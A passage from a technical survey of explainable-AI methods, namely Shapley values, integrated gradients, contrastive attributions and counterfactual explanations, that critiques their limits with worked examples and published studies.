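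B's zeros would also mislead a reader who looked at B alone. Changing either of its features would get the payment flagged, so both matter. Their importance is 0 because B and the baseline have the same score, though for different reasons.

With the average of all four inputs as the baseline, the starting score is ½. Fixing one feature leaves the score at ½, because half of the payments abroad and half of those at home are suspicious. Fixing the second feature moves it to 1 for A and 0 for B. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so A gets (¼, ¼) and B gets (−¼, −¼). A and B now seem to differ equally in both features. The other suspicious payment, at home after an announcement, also gets (¼, ¼), and the other harmless one gets (−¼, −¼), so these lists show only whether the screen flagged a payment.

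Another gap in A's list of (1, 0) affects the customer more directly, because the customer can't tell from the list whether announcing the trip would have helped. The screen's actual rule produces this list, but so would a rule that flags only unannounced foreign payments, or one that flags every foreign payment. Under the last rule, announcing the trip would have made no difference. Using payment B as the baseline instead changes the numbers.

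### Averages that hide how features combine

Part of the contrast would still be lost even if everyone agreed on the baseline. For example, suppose an input has two yes/no features, a and b, that are both 1, and the baseline sets both to 0. One model outputs "a AND b" and another outputs "a OR b". Both models output 1 for this input.

| Order in which features take their actual values | Changes under AND | Changes under OR |
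|---|---|---|
| a, then b | a adds 0, b adds 1 | a adds 1, b adds 0 |
| b, then a | b adds 0, a adds 1 | b adds 1, a adds 0 |
| Average (Shapley values) | a ½, b ½ | a ½, b ½ |

The lists are identical. But under AND, changing either feature reverses the outcome, while under OR you have to change both. The table of orders contains this difference, and the averaging removes it.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) builds a series of such cases with three yes/no features, all set to 1, and a system whose decision is yes when its score is at least 1. In the first, the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃. A₃ has the highest Shapley value, 10 compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂, but it can never change the decision. It adds to the score only if A₁ or A₂ is 1, and either of those is enough for a yes by itself.

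Computing the values for the yes/no decision instead of the score gives ½, ½ and 0. This fixes the first case, but a system that outputs yes only when A₁ and A₂ are both present gets the same three numbers, which is the AND/OR problem again. In their last example, the values for a scoring function are also ½, ½ and 0, yet removing A₃ alone reverses the decision. A₃ adds 1 in two of the six orders and subtracts 1 in another two, and its average contribution is 0.

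The same thing happens with realistic data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them to predict default. A simulated lender refused anyone whose estimated risk exceeded 23%. SHAP ranked loan size as the most important feature in all four refusals they examined. Two of these loans had the same most important features, but any of six minimal sets of changes would have reversed one refusal, and any of fifteen would have reversed the other. The only set they shared was reducing the loan to the average size.

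They then analyzed one refusal using only two features that the applicant might be able to change, the loan amount and the annual income. SHAP gave each feature a value of 0.5, and changing either one to its average would have been enough to get the loan. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5.

Although logistic regression is a linear method, its weights failed here because SHAP explained the thresholded decision, which is 1 or 0, in these case studies. A threshold turns even a weighted sum into something like AND or OR. An applicant who had each feature's contribution to the underlying sum, along with the distance to the threshold, could have worked out which changes were enough. That calculation isn't possible with a non-linear model.

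### Local slopes and distant changes

Curvature causes a different loss, because a contrastive question often concerns a large change, such as a much smaller loan, while a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a gradient is well defined because it describes a region of size zero, and so has little predictive power. Methods with a baseline cover a wider range, but they add up the effects across it.

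Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how little a user can learn from such a sum. In their set-up, a user wants to know how a model behaves as one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value, such as whether the score rises or falls as income increases. The user sees only the attributions for this one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about that behavior. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

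The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values, and the baseline must include some that lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Under these assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

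Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when it is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss achieves ½ for both, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model further out, where the baseline still has some weight. These changes can give the attribution any value. A model in which income helps and one in which it hurts can therefore have the same attribution for income. Conversely, Bilodeau and colleagues plot single-feature models that agree exactly within 0.2 of the input but have SHAP values of 0 and 1.

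This is a worst-case result about what attributions guarantee, and it doesn't show that they mislead in most cases. It does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. Someone who knows more about the model, such as how it was trained, might still succeed. The plain gradient, which isn't a complete method, gives the right answer for small enough changes. The theorem also doesn't apply to the payment screen, because a yes/no feature has no neighbourhood to move in. The user can always run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose score never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would reveal more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features shifts the output by over 1%, without false alarms.

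Two further results suggest that the worst case isn't rare. For simple models of the form f(x) = cxⁿ − x, with c drawn from a bell curve, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for a range of baselines. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the score, for changes within 10% of the feature's range, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because the networks there had learned simple functions, but no method did well on the images.

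### Should an irrelevant feature ever score highest?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise the more basic objection that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, illustrate the objection with a small decision tree over four yes/no features. The tree outputs 1 only when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For an input of four zeros it outputs 0. The last three zeros are enough to guarantee this, so the first feature is irrelevant. But with the average output over all sixteen inputs as the baseline, the first feature has a Shapley value of about 0.172, while the other three have about −0.120 each.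 The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value because only three of the sixteen inputs give 1, and all three have 0 as their first feature. Fixing that feature at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, even though the actual output is 0.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature scored exactly 0 for at least one input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Each function has sixteen inputs and is counted if even one of them shows the problem, so the problem is less frequent for any one prediction than these percentages suggest. By their count, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about a tenth of all combinations of function and input, and ranked first in roughly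 one in 630.

One reply is that Shapley values were never meant to measure relevance in this sense. The four scores add up to −3/16, exactly the gap between the output and the average, as completeness requires. Marques-Silva and Huang consider another defence, that the first feature's opposite sign explains its high score. They reject it because the first feature plays no role in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it.

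That rejection seems too quick when the question is contrastive. Changing any one of the other three features would turn the output into 1, but only because the first feature is 0. The first feature therefore belongs in a full contrastive explanation, like the foreign origin of payments A and B. But a Shapley list would still mislead the reader, because it presents the first feature as the largest contributor without showing that the effect of changing the others depends on it.

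It is less clear how often this affects practical models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a later paper in the same dispute, concedes that the earlier evidence relied on enumerating functions, which does not scale beyond a few features.

### Watermarks and bright pixels

These objections all assume that an attribution at least depends on what the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this for image classifiers. They made three training sets from 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set used the clue. On a standard measure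 of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

If attributions reflect what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly for these networks. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP, and with all five the watermark stood out for every network. Pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access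 to the model.

Clark and colleagues next reversed the stored brightness values, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but three of the five methods now tended to give the watermark less importance instead of more. This may be because of how attributions are calculated. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of all zeros, a pixel with a low number gets only a small attribution unless its slope is very steep.

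This experiment's conclusions are limited because Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the default settings of each method, and they discarded the signs of the attributions. The effect of training was small but statistically clear. A network could also respond to a watermark it had never seen in training, in which case a high attribution would be accurate. This explanation is less plausible for networks trained on the uninformative watermark, because they were almost equally accurate on pictures with and without it.

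### What the lists are good for

The best-known success of attribution also involves a watermark. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to examine a classifier that distinguished pictures of horses from pictures of cars. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than in the other. The classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut, which an ordinary accuracy report would not have revealed.

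Clark and colleagues' results limit what one may infer from such a map, because a conspicuous watermark may be highlighted whether or not the classifier relies on it. The results don't refute the discovery, and a map can still suggest which feature to test. An engineer can then remove the watermark from some pictures and see whether the labels change. Schuster and Boge (2025) similarly argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that SHAP attributions do not generally establish causes but can sometimes identify candidates for an independent test to confirm.

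Fernández-Loría and colleagues also don't blame the methods for failing at a task they weren't designed for. Importance weights measure how much features matter to a prediction, work with any model, and let a user compare models without knowing how they are built. If a bank wants to know whether its payment screen relies on the customer's postcode, a high rank for the postcode is a good reason to investigate. The customer in case A has a different question, which requires information about how features combine.

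### Do interaction indices repair the loss?

Since much of the damage comes from squeezing combined effects into single numbers, one remedy is to report the combinations separately. An interaction index does this. For two features it is

I(a, b) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅),

the effect of giving both features their actual values, minus the effects of each alone. For the example above this gives +1 under AND, where the features achieve something only together, and −1 under OR, where the second adds nothing to the first. Two models with the same Shapley values now have different explanations.

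It also improves the comparison between the two payments. Each feature gets its effect when it acts alone on the baseline (0, 0), and the interaction gets a separate entry. Payment A gets 1 for foreign origin, 0 for the announcement and 0 for the pair. Payment B gets 1, 1 and −2. Foreign origin now has the same value in both lists, as it should. The announcement adds 1 by itself but subtracts 2 in combination with foreign origin, so it lowers the score by 1 and clears the payment. The numbers also give the covering rule, score = a + b − 2ab, which is correct for all four kinds of payment.

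The number of possible combinations rises steeply with the number of features. Thirty features have 435 pairs, which is already a long list, and more than a billion combinations of all sizes. An index that stops at pairs must either leave out the larger combinations or fold them into the smaller ones, which repeats the original problem at the level of pairs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features. It proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group attributions can succeed. However, someone still has to find the right groups, and a contrastive question may need different groups for its two cases.

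No index of this kind recovers the internal steps. Schuster and Boge note that explanations that work with any model come from observing the model's outputs. Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every payment, so Shapley values and interaction indices computed from those outputs are the same for both. The formula a + b − 2ab happens to match the counting and cancelling in network 1, but it would be wrong as an account of the two detectors in network 2.

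Computing a gradient involves a network's internal units, but the result shows little of what they did. In network 1, the announcement in payment B affects the score through the counting unit, with a slope of +1, and through the cancelling unit, with a slope of −2. The gradient is the sum of these slopes, −1. A reader who sees only the −1 can't know that the two units had opposite effects, or that the cancelling unit cleared the payment.

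## Attributions computed against a named alternative

Shapley values and integrated gradients contrast an input's score with a baseline's, but the person asking for an explanation usually has a different contrast in mind. An engineer can match that contrast by changing the score being attributed or the baseline. To explain why a model answered "crow" rather than "magpie", the engineer can attribute the difference between those two scores instead of the "crow" score alone. If a customer asks why a screening model flagged payment A but cleared payment B, the engineer can use B as the baseline.

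### The difference between two scores

Suppose a model scores three classes from two yes/no features, f for feathers and k for being black all over:

crow = 3f + 2k

magpie = 3f − k

cat = −f + 2k

For a picture of a crow, both features are 1. The scores are 5, 2 and 1, so the model predicts "crow". With a baseline of zeros, the attributions equal the weights.

| Output explained | Feathers | Black all over |
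|---|---|---|
| Crow | 3 | 2 |
| Magpie | 3 | −1 |
| Cat | −1 | 2 |
| Crow minus magpie | 0 | 3 |
| Crow minus cat | 4 | 0 |

Feathers rank first in the ordinary list for "crow", but they add 3 to both the crow and magpie scores, so they contribute nothing to the difference between the two. If the foil is "cat", blackness cancels instead. A feature cancels completely only when it supports both classes equally. If feathers added 2 to the magpie score, they would keep an importance of 1.

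For gradients, Shapley values and integrated gradients, attributing the difference between two classes' scores gives the same result as subtracting one class's list from the other's. A reader with both original lists could therefore work out the new one. Providing it spares the reader the comparison that Miller complained was left to them. Because the method compares signed numbers rather than ranks, it also avoids the problem that van der Waa and colleagues found with a feature that ranks first for both classes.

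The case for naming a foil is strongest when a model has many possible outputs. A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to such choices. The simplest deletes a word from the text and measures how the two scores respond:

importance of word i = [q(target) − q(target without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)],

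where q is the model's output for a candidate next word. In their example, the model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually highlight "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When the foil is "crying", the word "dog" stands out, and when it is "walking", the word "stop" does.

Yin and Neubig tested this on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. For instance, "teenagers" is the reason to continue "Many teenagers were helping" with "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, the contrastive lists matched these deciding words better than the ordinary lists did. The benefit to people was small. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, and were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Switching from ordinary to contrastive explanations raised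 their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with one method, and from 63.1% to 64.6% with word deletion.

### A contrast with all the other classes

When nobody has named a foil, the contrast can cover every other class. Most classifiers with several classes turn their scores y into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The slope of the probability of class t is then

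∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (∇yₜ − Σ αₛ∇yₛ), with αₛ = e^(yₛ) / Σ e^(yₖ),

where both sums leave out t. The second bracket subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' slopes from the slope of class t, and the closest rivals get the most weight. An engineer who computes the gradient of the probability instead of the raw score therefore gets a contrastive explanation without any further work. For the crow picture, the weights are 0.73 for "magpie" and 0.27 for "cat". The contrast gives feathers 1.08 and blackness 2.19, which reverses their order in the ordinary list.

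Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). They changed the pixels of test images very slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Changes along the ordinary gradient raised the target class's raw score, whereas changes along the weighted contrast, or along the contrast with only the highest-scoring other class, raised its probability and the network's accuracy. A class's raw score can rise without its probability rising, because the other classes' scores may rise too.

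Eriksson and colleagues also repeated a test on photographs of birds where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability averaged 0.29. When they blurred everything except the regions that supported the runner-up, its share rose to 0.46 with ordinary maps and to 0.76 with contrastive ones. However, their heat maps looked different from the published ones. They also had to correct an equation, and they learned from Wang and Wang that the original paper gave the wrong size for the pixel changes.

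### Saliency maps that look the same for every class

An ordinary attribution map for an image classifier may fail to separate two classes. Layer-wise relevance propagation makes such a map by passing a class's score backwards through the network and dividing it among the units that contributed. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied it to three well-known networks and found almost identical maps for a picture's three most likely classes, and even for ten classes chosen at random. They argue that this happens because only units active for the picture can receive a share of the score, and the same units are active whichever class is being explained.

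Their remedy for a picture of a zebra is to construct an artificial class, "non-zebra". They divide the zebra score equally among all the other classes, pass it back through the network, subtract the resulting map from the zebra map and set negative values to zero. The subtraction removes what the maps share, such as the outline of the animal. But setting negative values to zero hides the evidence for the alternative, which someone would need to see to understand why "crow" only narrowly beat "magpie".

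Another popular method, Grad-CAM, combines the outputs of a late layer into a map, weighting each by how strongly it affects the class's score. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer "why P, rather than Q?" without changing the input image.

All of these methods need a sensible foil, which is harder to choose when a photograph contains several objects. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture for which a network's top answers were cello (84%), acoustic guitar (8%), banjo (4%), violin (2%) and electric guitar (1%). Cello and violin are rival labels for one object, while the guitars and banjo are rival labels for another. Contrasting "cello" with all the other labels would mix the question of where the cello is with the question of why it isn't a violin.

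Xie and colleagues therefore group the classes first. They run the network on its training images and put two classes in the same group if they often appear together among the top answers. For a new picture, they subtract maps to contrast the groups, then the classes within each group. In the example, the first step separates the two sides of the picture. The second highlights the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin".

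They also asked 120 students to match two heat maps to two easily confused labels, where guessing would be right half the time. Students with machine learning experience were right 45% of the time with separate maps for each class and 83% of the time with two-stage maps. Beginners were right 40% and 75% of the time. This improvement is much larger than the one Yin and Neubig found, but the tasks differ. The subtraction is designed to make the two maps distinguishable, and matching them to labels tests that directly.

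### Two labels, one contrast

None of this helps much with the payment screen. Suppose the screen had a second score for "clear", equal to 1 minus the suspicion score s. The difference between the scores would be 2s − 1, so every attribution would double. If the baseline were a payment at home with no announcement, payment A's list would change from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the customer would still not know whether announcing her trip would have helped.

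With only two labels, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so an ordinary attribution already includes the contrast. Subtracting one label's score from another's helps when there are at least three labels. An attribution of the crow score minus the magpie score still depends on the baseline the picture is compared with.

### The comparison case as the baseline

The customer's second question, about A and B, requires a different baseline. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, among others, have argued for choosing a Shapley value's baseline to fit the question. Here the calculation starts from payment B, where both features are 1 and the score is 0, and changes its features to those of payment A. Foreign origin is the same in both payments, so it contributes 0 whichever feature is changed first. Removing the announcement raises the score from 0 to 1. The list for A against B is therefore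 (0, 1), which is the input difference. Integrated gradients give the same result.

For any model, a feature with the same value in both cases gets an attribution of 0, because replacing it changes nothing. The explanation therefore never includes a shared feature, as Lipton's difference condition requires of an explanation in terms of inputs.

When the cases differ in several features, the method also has to divide the difference in score among them. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) does this by comparing an applicant with an altered version of the same applicant that the model would accept. In its example, a model refuses a credit card to a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 but would approve one if the applicant were 28 and earned $4,000. The change raises the score from 0.2 to 0.95, and the Shapley values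 attribute 53.3% of the increase to salary and 46.7% to age. Ordinary SHAP values would not add up to this increase, because they start from the average score instead of the applicant's score.

The division still relies on averaging. In the same example, changing the age has its full effect only after the salary has changed, which a pair of percentages can't show. Meulemeester and colleagues therefore also propose a chart of the score for every combination of changes. This is practical when only a few features differ, since two changes have four combinations and five have 32. But when two real applicants differ in twelve features, there are 4,096 combinations, many of which may describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years of work experience.

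A group can also serve as the baseline, for example if the customer asks why the screen flagged her payment when it clears others. The screen clears two kinds of payment. Compared with payment B, A's list is (0, 1), and compared with a payment at home without an announcement, it is (1, 0). If the group contains equal numbers of both, the Shapley values are the average, (½, ½). In each comparison a single feature accounts for the whole difference, but the average doesn't show this. A group baseline is more informative when its members resemble one another, such as payments abroad that the screen cleared.

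Even the correct list for A against B, (0, 1), does not determine the covering rule, because the simpler rule that flags only unannounced foreign payments gives the same list.

### Keeping only what separates two labels

The methods so far assign the contrast to inputs. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply it to the values inside a network, though only at the last layer before the scores. Let h be the list of hidden values in that layer. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these values, so each class has its own list of weights, w. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a direction

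u = w(fact) − w(foil),

and the model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when u·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, is above zero. Anything in h at right angles to u adds equally to both scores. Jacovi and colleagues remove it by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u.

If the hidden values are the two features of the crow example, then h = (1, 1), the direction for "crow" rather than "magpie" is (0, 3), and the projection of h onto that direction is (0, 1). The projection removes the feathers feature and leaves the difference of 3 between the scores unchanged.

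To find out what the model uses for a particular contrast, they remove something from the input or from the hidden values and measure how the balance between the two labels shifts. If p and q are the probabilities before and after the removal, the measure is

δ = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)].

They first tested the method on a model trained with planted words that marked particular classes, and the method found those words. They then examined a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models often rely on shortcuts, such as answering "follows" when every important word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Removing information about this overlap gave δ = 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". The overlap therefore helped the model choose between "follows"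 and "neither", but made almost no difference to its choice between "follows" and "contradicts".

The second case study was a model that assigns one of 27 professions to a short biography. Removing information about gender from the hidden values had its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney" (δ = 0.804). In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. Hiding only names and pronouns in the text had a smaller average effect on the same choice, about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for "paralegal" rather than "accountant". The effect may be smaller because other words also indicate gender, or because removing gender from the hidden values also removed other information.

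This is useful evidence of bias that an ordinary importance list might not reveal, since the list would not show which choice between professions depended on gender. But the removal works only on information that a linear method can detect in the last layer. As Jacovi and colleagues note, an earlier layer could still have used the information even if removing it from the last layer had no effect.

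### How much naming the foil changes

An engineer's choice between contrastive and ordinary lists matters little if the two are nearly the same in practice. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared them for nine language models from three families, using four collections of English texts. A correlation of 1 would mean that both lists ranked the words in the same order. On the two collections where the models judged whether a text was positive or negative, the correlation was above 0.99, as expected with two labels. The table gives the correlations for the other two collections.

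| Model family (small, medium, large) | Biographies, 5 medical professions | Articles on animals, 8 classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

For RoBERTa the foil makes little difference, while for T5 it often makes a large one. Unlike the other models, T5 writes its label as text, choosing from a whole vocabulary. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations may be most useful for models that generate text, in line with Yin and Neubig's argument. For RoBERTa in particular, the ordinary and contrastive lists were also more alike when the model was more certain of its label. Two lists can correlate highly and still differ at the top. In one hand-picked biography of a nurse, "worked" ranked first in RoBERTa's ordinary list and "abortion" in the contrastive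 one.

Eberle and colleagues also tested the common claim that people explain contrastively by default. For 100 of the biographies, they asked people to mark the words that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or why that person was a nurse rather than a physician. People marked about eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. Otherwise their choices were similar, and the models' contrastive lists matched those choices no better than the ordinary lists did. The experiment is weak evidence against Miller's finding, because someone asked to justify "nurse" among five medical professions may already have the other four in mind. It also used few labels, and Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ with hundreds of closely related ones.

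These results seem to conflict with those of Gu and colleagues, whose ordinary maps were so alike across classes that subtracting them changed almost everything. But the methods differ. In most layers, Gu and colleagues used a version of relevance propagation that ignores negative weights, so their maps could not show that a feature counted against a class. A method that keeps negative evidence already captures some of what a contrast between classes would show.

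*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the confusion over saliency maps comes from not stating which question a map answers. It sorts questions by reference frame (whether there is a foil) and by granularity (whether the question concerns a class or a group of classes). "Why a husky?" concerns a class and "Why a dog?" a group, both without a foil. Adding a foil gives questions such as "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" for classes and "Why a car and not a truck?" for groups. A question can also mix the levels, as in "Why a sports car and not another kind of car?"

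They devised four tests for such questions, each of which blacks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how the relevant probabilities change. They then adapted ten methods to each question and compared them on four networks and three image datasets. Scores differed considerably between methods. For contrasts between two classes on one network, integrated gradients scored 13.6, an adapted SHAP 16.8, Grad-CAM 22.7 and iterated integrated attributions, which combine several layers, 25.2. Three of the researchers had helped develop this last method.

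Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the scores that it is easier to explain a group than a class, and harder to contrast a class with its whole group than with one rival. This is plausible, but the four tests use different formulas. For example, the test for two classes includes the lead that one class had before any pixels were removed, while the others measure only changes. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing a method for each question than for judging which question is harder. They also do not show how much a contrastive map improves on an ordinary one, because each method was already adapted to the question.

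### The same answer for both payment networks

When payment A is compared with payment B, networks 1 and 2 have the same attribution list, (0, 1). Their Shapley values are identical because their outputs are identical. Integrated gradients adds the opposing effects of network 1's two units into a single total.

Jacovi and colleagues' projection gets closer to the internal steps, but it removes the difference between the two networks. In network 1, payment B has hidden values of 2 and 1, and the weights that produce the score are 1 and −2. The weighted sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so the projection is (0, 0). In network 2, payment B activates neither detector, so the projection is also (0, 0). The projection is therefore the same for two active units whose contributions cancel as for two inactive units.

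## Smallest changes that alter the outcome

Attributions divide a difference in score among the features. The customer in case A may care more about what would have got her payment through. A counterfactual explanation shows this by describing a changed input, usually the nearest one, for which the model gives a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan at £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the actual values of some variables and other values for them that would have changed the score, with everything else constant.

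A counterfactual explanation describes the model, so it can be true even when the model is wrong about the world. If a lender's model gives higher scores to Capricorns, it is correct to tell a Capricorn applicant that "a different star sign would have lowered your score", even though star signs have no effect on whether people repay.

### Searching for a nearby input

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Given an input x, the search looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

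c · loss(x′) + distance(x, x′) + γ · implausibility(x′).

The loss is high while the model still gives the old label, the distance keeps x′ close to x, and the last term keeps x′ realistic. The constants c and γ set the relative weights of these three terms.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use a version of this for neural networks. Their loss is

max{score of the old class − highest score of any other class, −κ}.

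The classification loss falls as another class's score approaches and then passes the original class's score, and it stops falling once the lead reaches κ. The distance is the sum of the squared changes to all the features, plus β times the sum of their absolute values. The absolute-value term keeps the explanation short, because at each step the search shrinks every change by β and sets the smallest ones to zero. The plausibility penalty uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct typical inputs. It tends to reconstruct unusual inputs badly, so the penalty is the gap between the changed input x′ and its reconstruction.

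Which change counts as smallest can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a lender grants a loan when the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, minus five for each late repayment, is at least 35. An applicant with an income of £35,000 and two late repayments scores 25 and is refused. She would get the loan with £10,000 more income, or with no late repayments. In raw numbers, removing the late repayments is the smaller change, at 2 compared with 10 for income. But suppose incomes typically vary by £20,000 between applicants and late repayments by one. Dividing each change by that variation gives 0.5 for income and 2 for repayments, so the higher income becomes the nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues recommend no single distance and say the choice should depend on the case.

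Plausibility also depends on judgement. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the autoencoder for pictures of handwritten digits. They left it out for brain scans, because they had too few scans to train one, and for invoices, because every combination of values seemed reasonable to them. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related variables together, such as income and career, so that the explanation describes a possible future.

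The payment screen has so few inputs that one can try them all, but a search that follows slopes could fail even here. In network 2, both slopes are 0 at payment B, so the search would have no direction to move in, even though changing either feature would get the payment flagged.

### What is present and what is missing

Dhurandhar and colleagues add a second idea, borrowed from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and no sputum, the doctor will probably diagnose flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives. The chills and sputum are pertinent negatives, because the diagnosis depends on their absence.

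The pertinent positives are a minimal part of the input that gets the same label when everything else is left blank. The pertinent negatives are a minimal addition that would change the label. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that still looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. The search for negatives can only add to the input and the search for positives can only remove from it, whereas an ordinary counterfactual search can do both at once.

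They tested this on a company's invoices, which a network with 512 ReLU units sorted into low, medium and high risk. Experts judged the explanations of 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. These figures are presumably averages of several judgements, since neither corresponds to a whole number of invoices. The features that LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked as supporting the label did nearly as well as the positives, at 86.6% and 88.2%. The main gain is the negatives, for which the other methods had no good equivalent. For every explanation, the positives alone kept the network's label and the negatives changed it, but the search is designed to find inputs that do this.

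The method may not answer the contrastive question a person has, as one medium-risk invoice shows. Its pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from a list of forbidden parties, which explains why the risk was medium rather than high. The search had picked "high" because it was the nearer class, so the result didn't explain why the risk was not low.

On the payment screen, the method works well for A and badly for B. A's pertinent positive is its foreign origin, since a foreign payment with nothing else recorded gets flagged, and its pertinent negative is the announcement. "The screen flagged it because it came from abroad and had no announcement" is a good explanation. B has no pertinent negative because both its features are already 1, so there is nothing to add. Its pertinent positive is empty, because a payment with both features blank is also clear. The explanation for A also depends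 on how the bank stores its data. If the bank recorded a *missing* announcement as 1, A would have no pertinent negative either.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and changing it

A's foreign origin gets the payment flagged only if the announcement stays absent, so it does not guarantee the flag. Logical methods define explanations by what the model does for every possible value of the remaining features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds for a single input:

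- A *guaranteeing set* is a minimal set of features whose actual values fix the label, whatever values the others take. They use the name "abductive explanation".
- A *change set* is a minimal set of features that could alter the label by taking other values, while the rest stay as they are. Their name for this is "contrastive explanation", in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject.

"Minimal" here means that no feature can be left out. It doesn't mean that no other set has fewer members.

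Changing either payment A's foreign origin (a) or its lack of announcement (b) is enough to clear it, so its change sets are {a} and {b}. The only guaranteeing set is {a, b}, because someone who knows only that the payment came from abroad, or only that it was unannounced, cannot be sure that the screen flags it.

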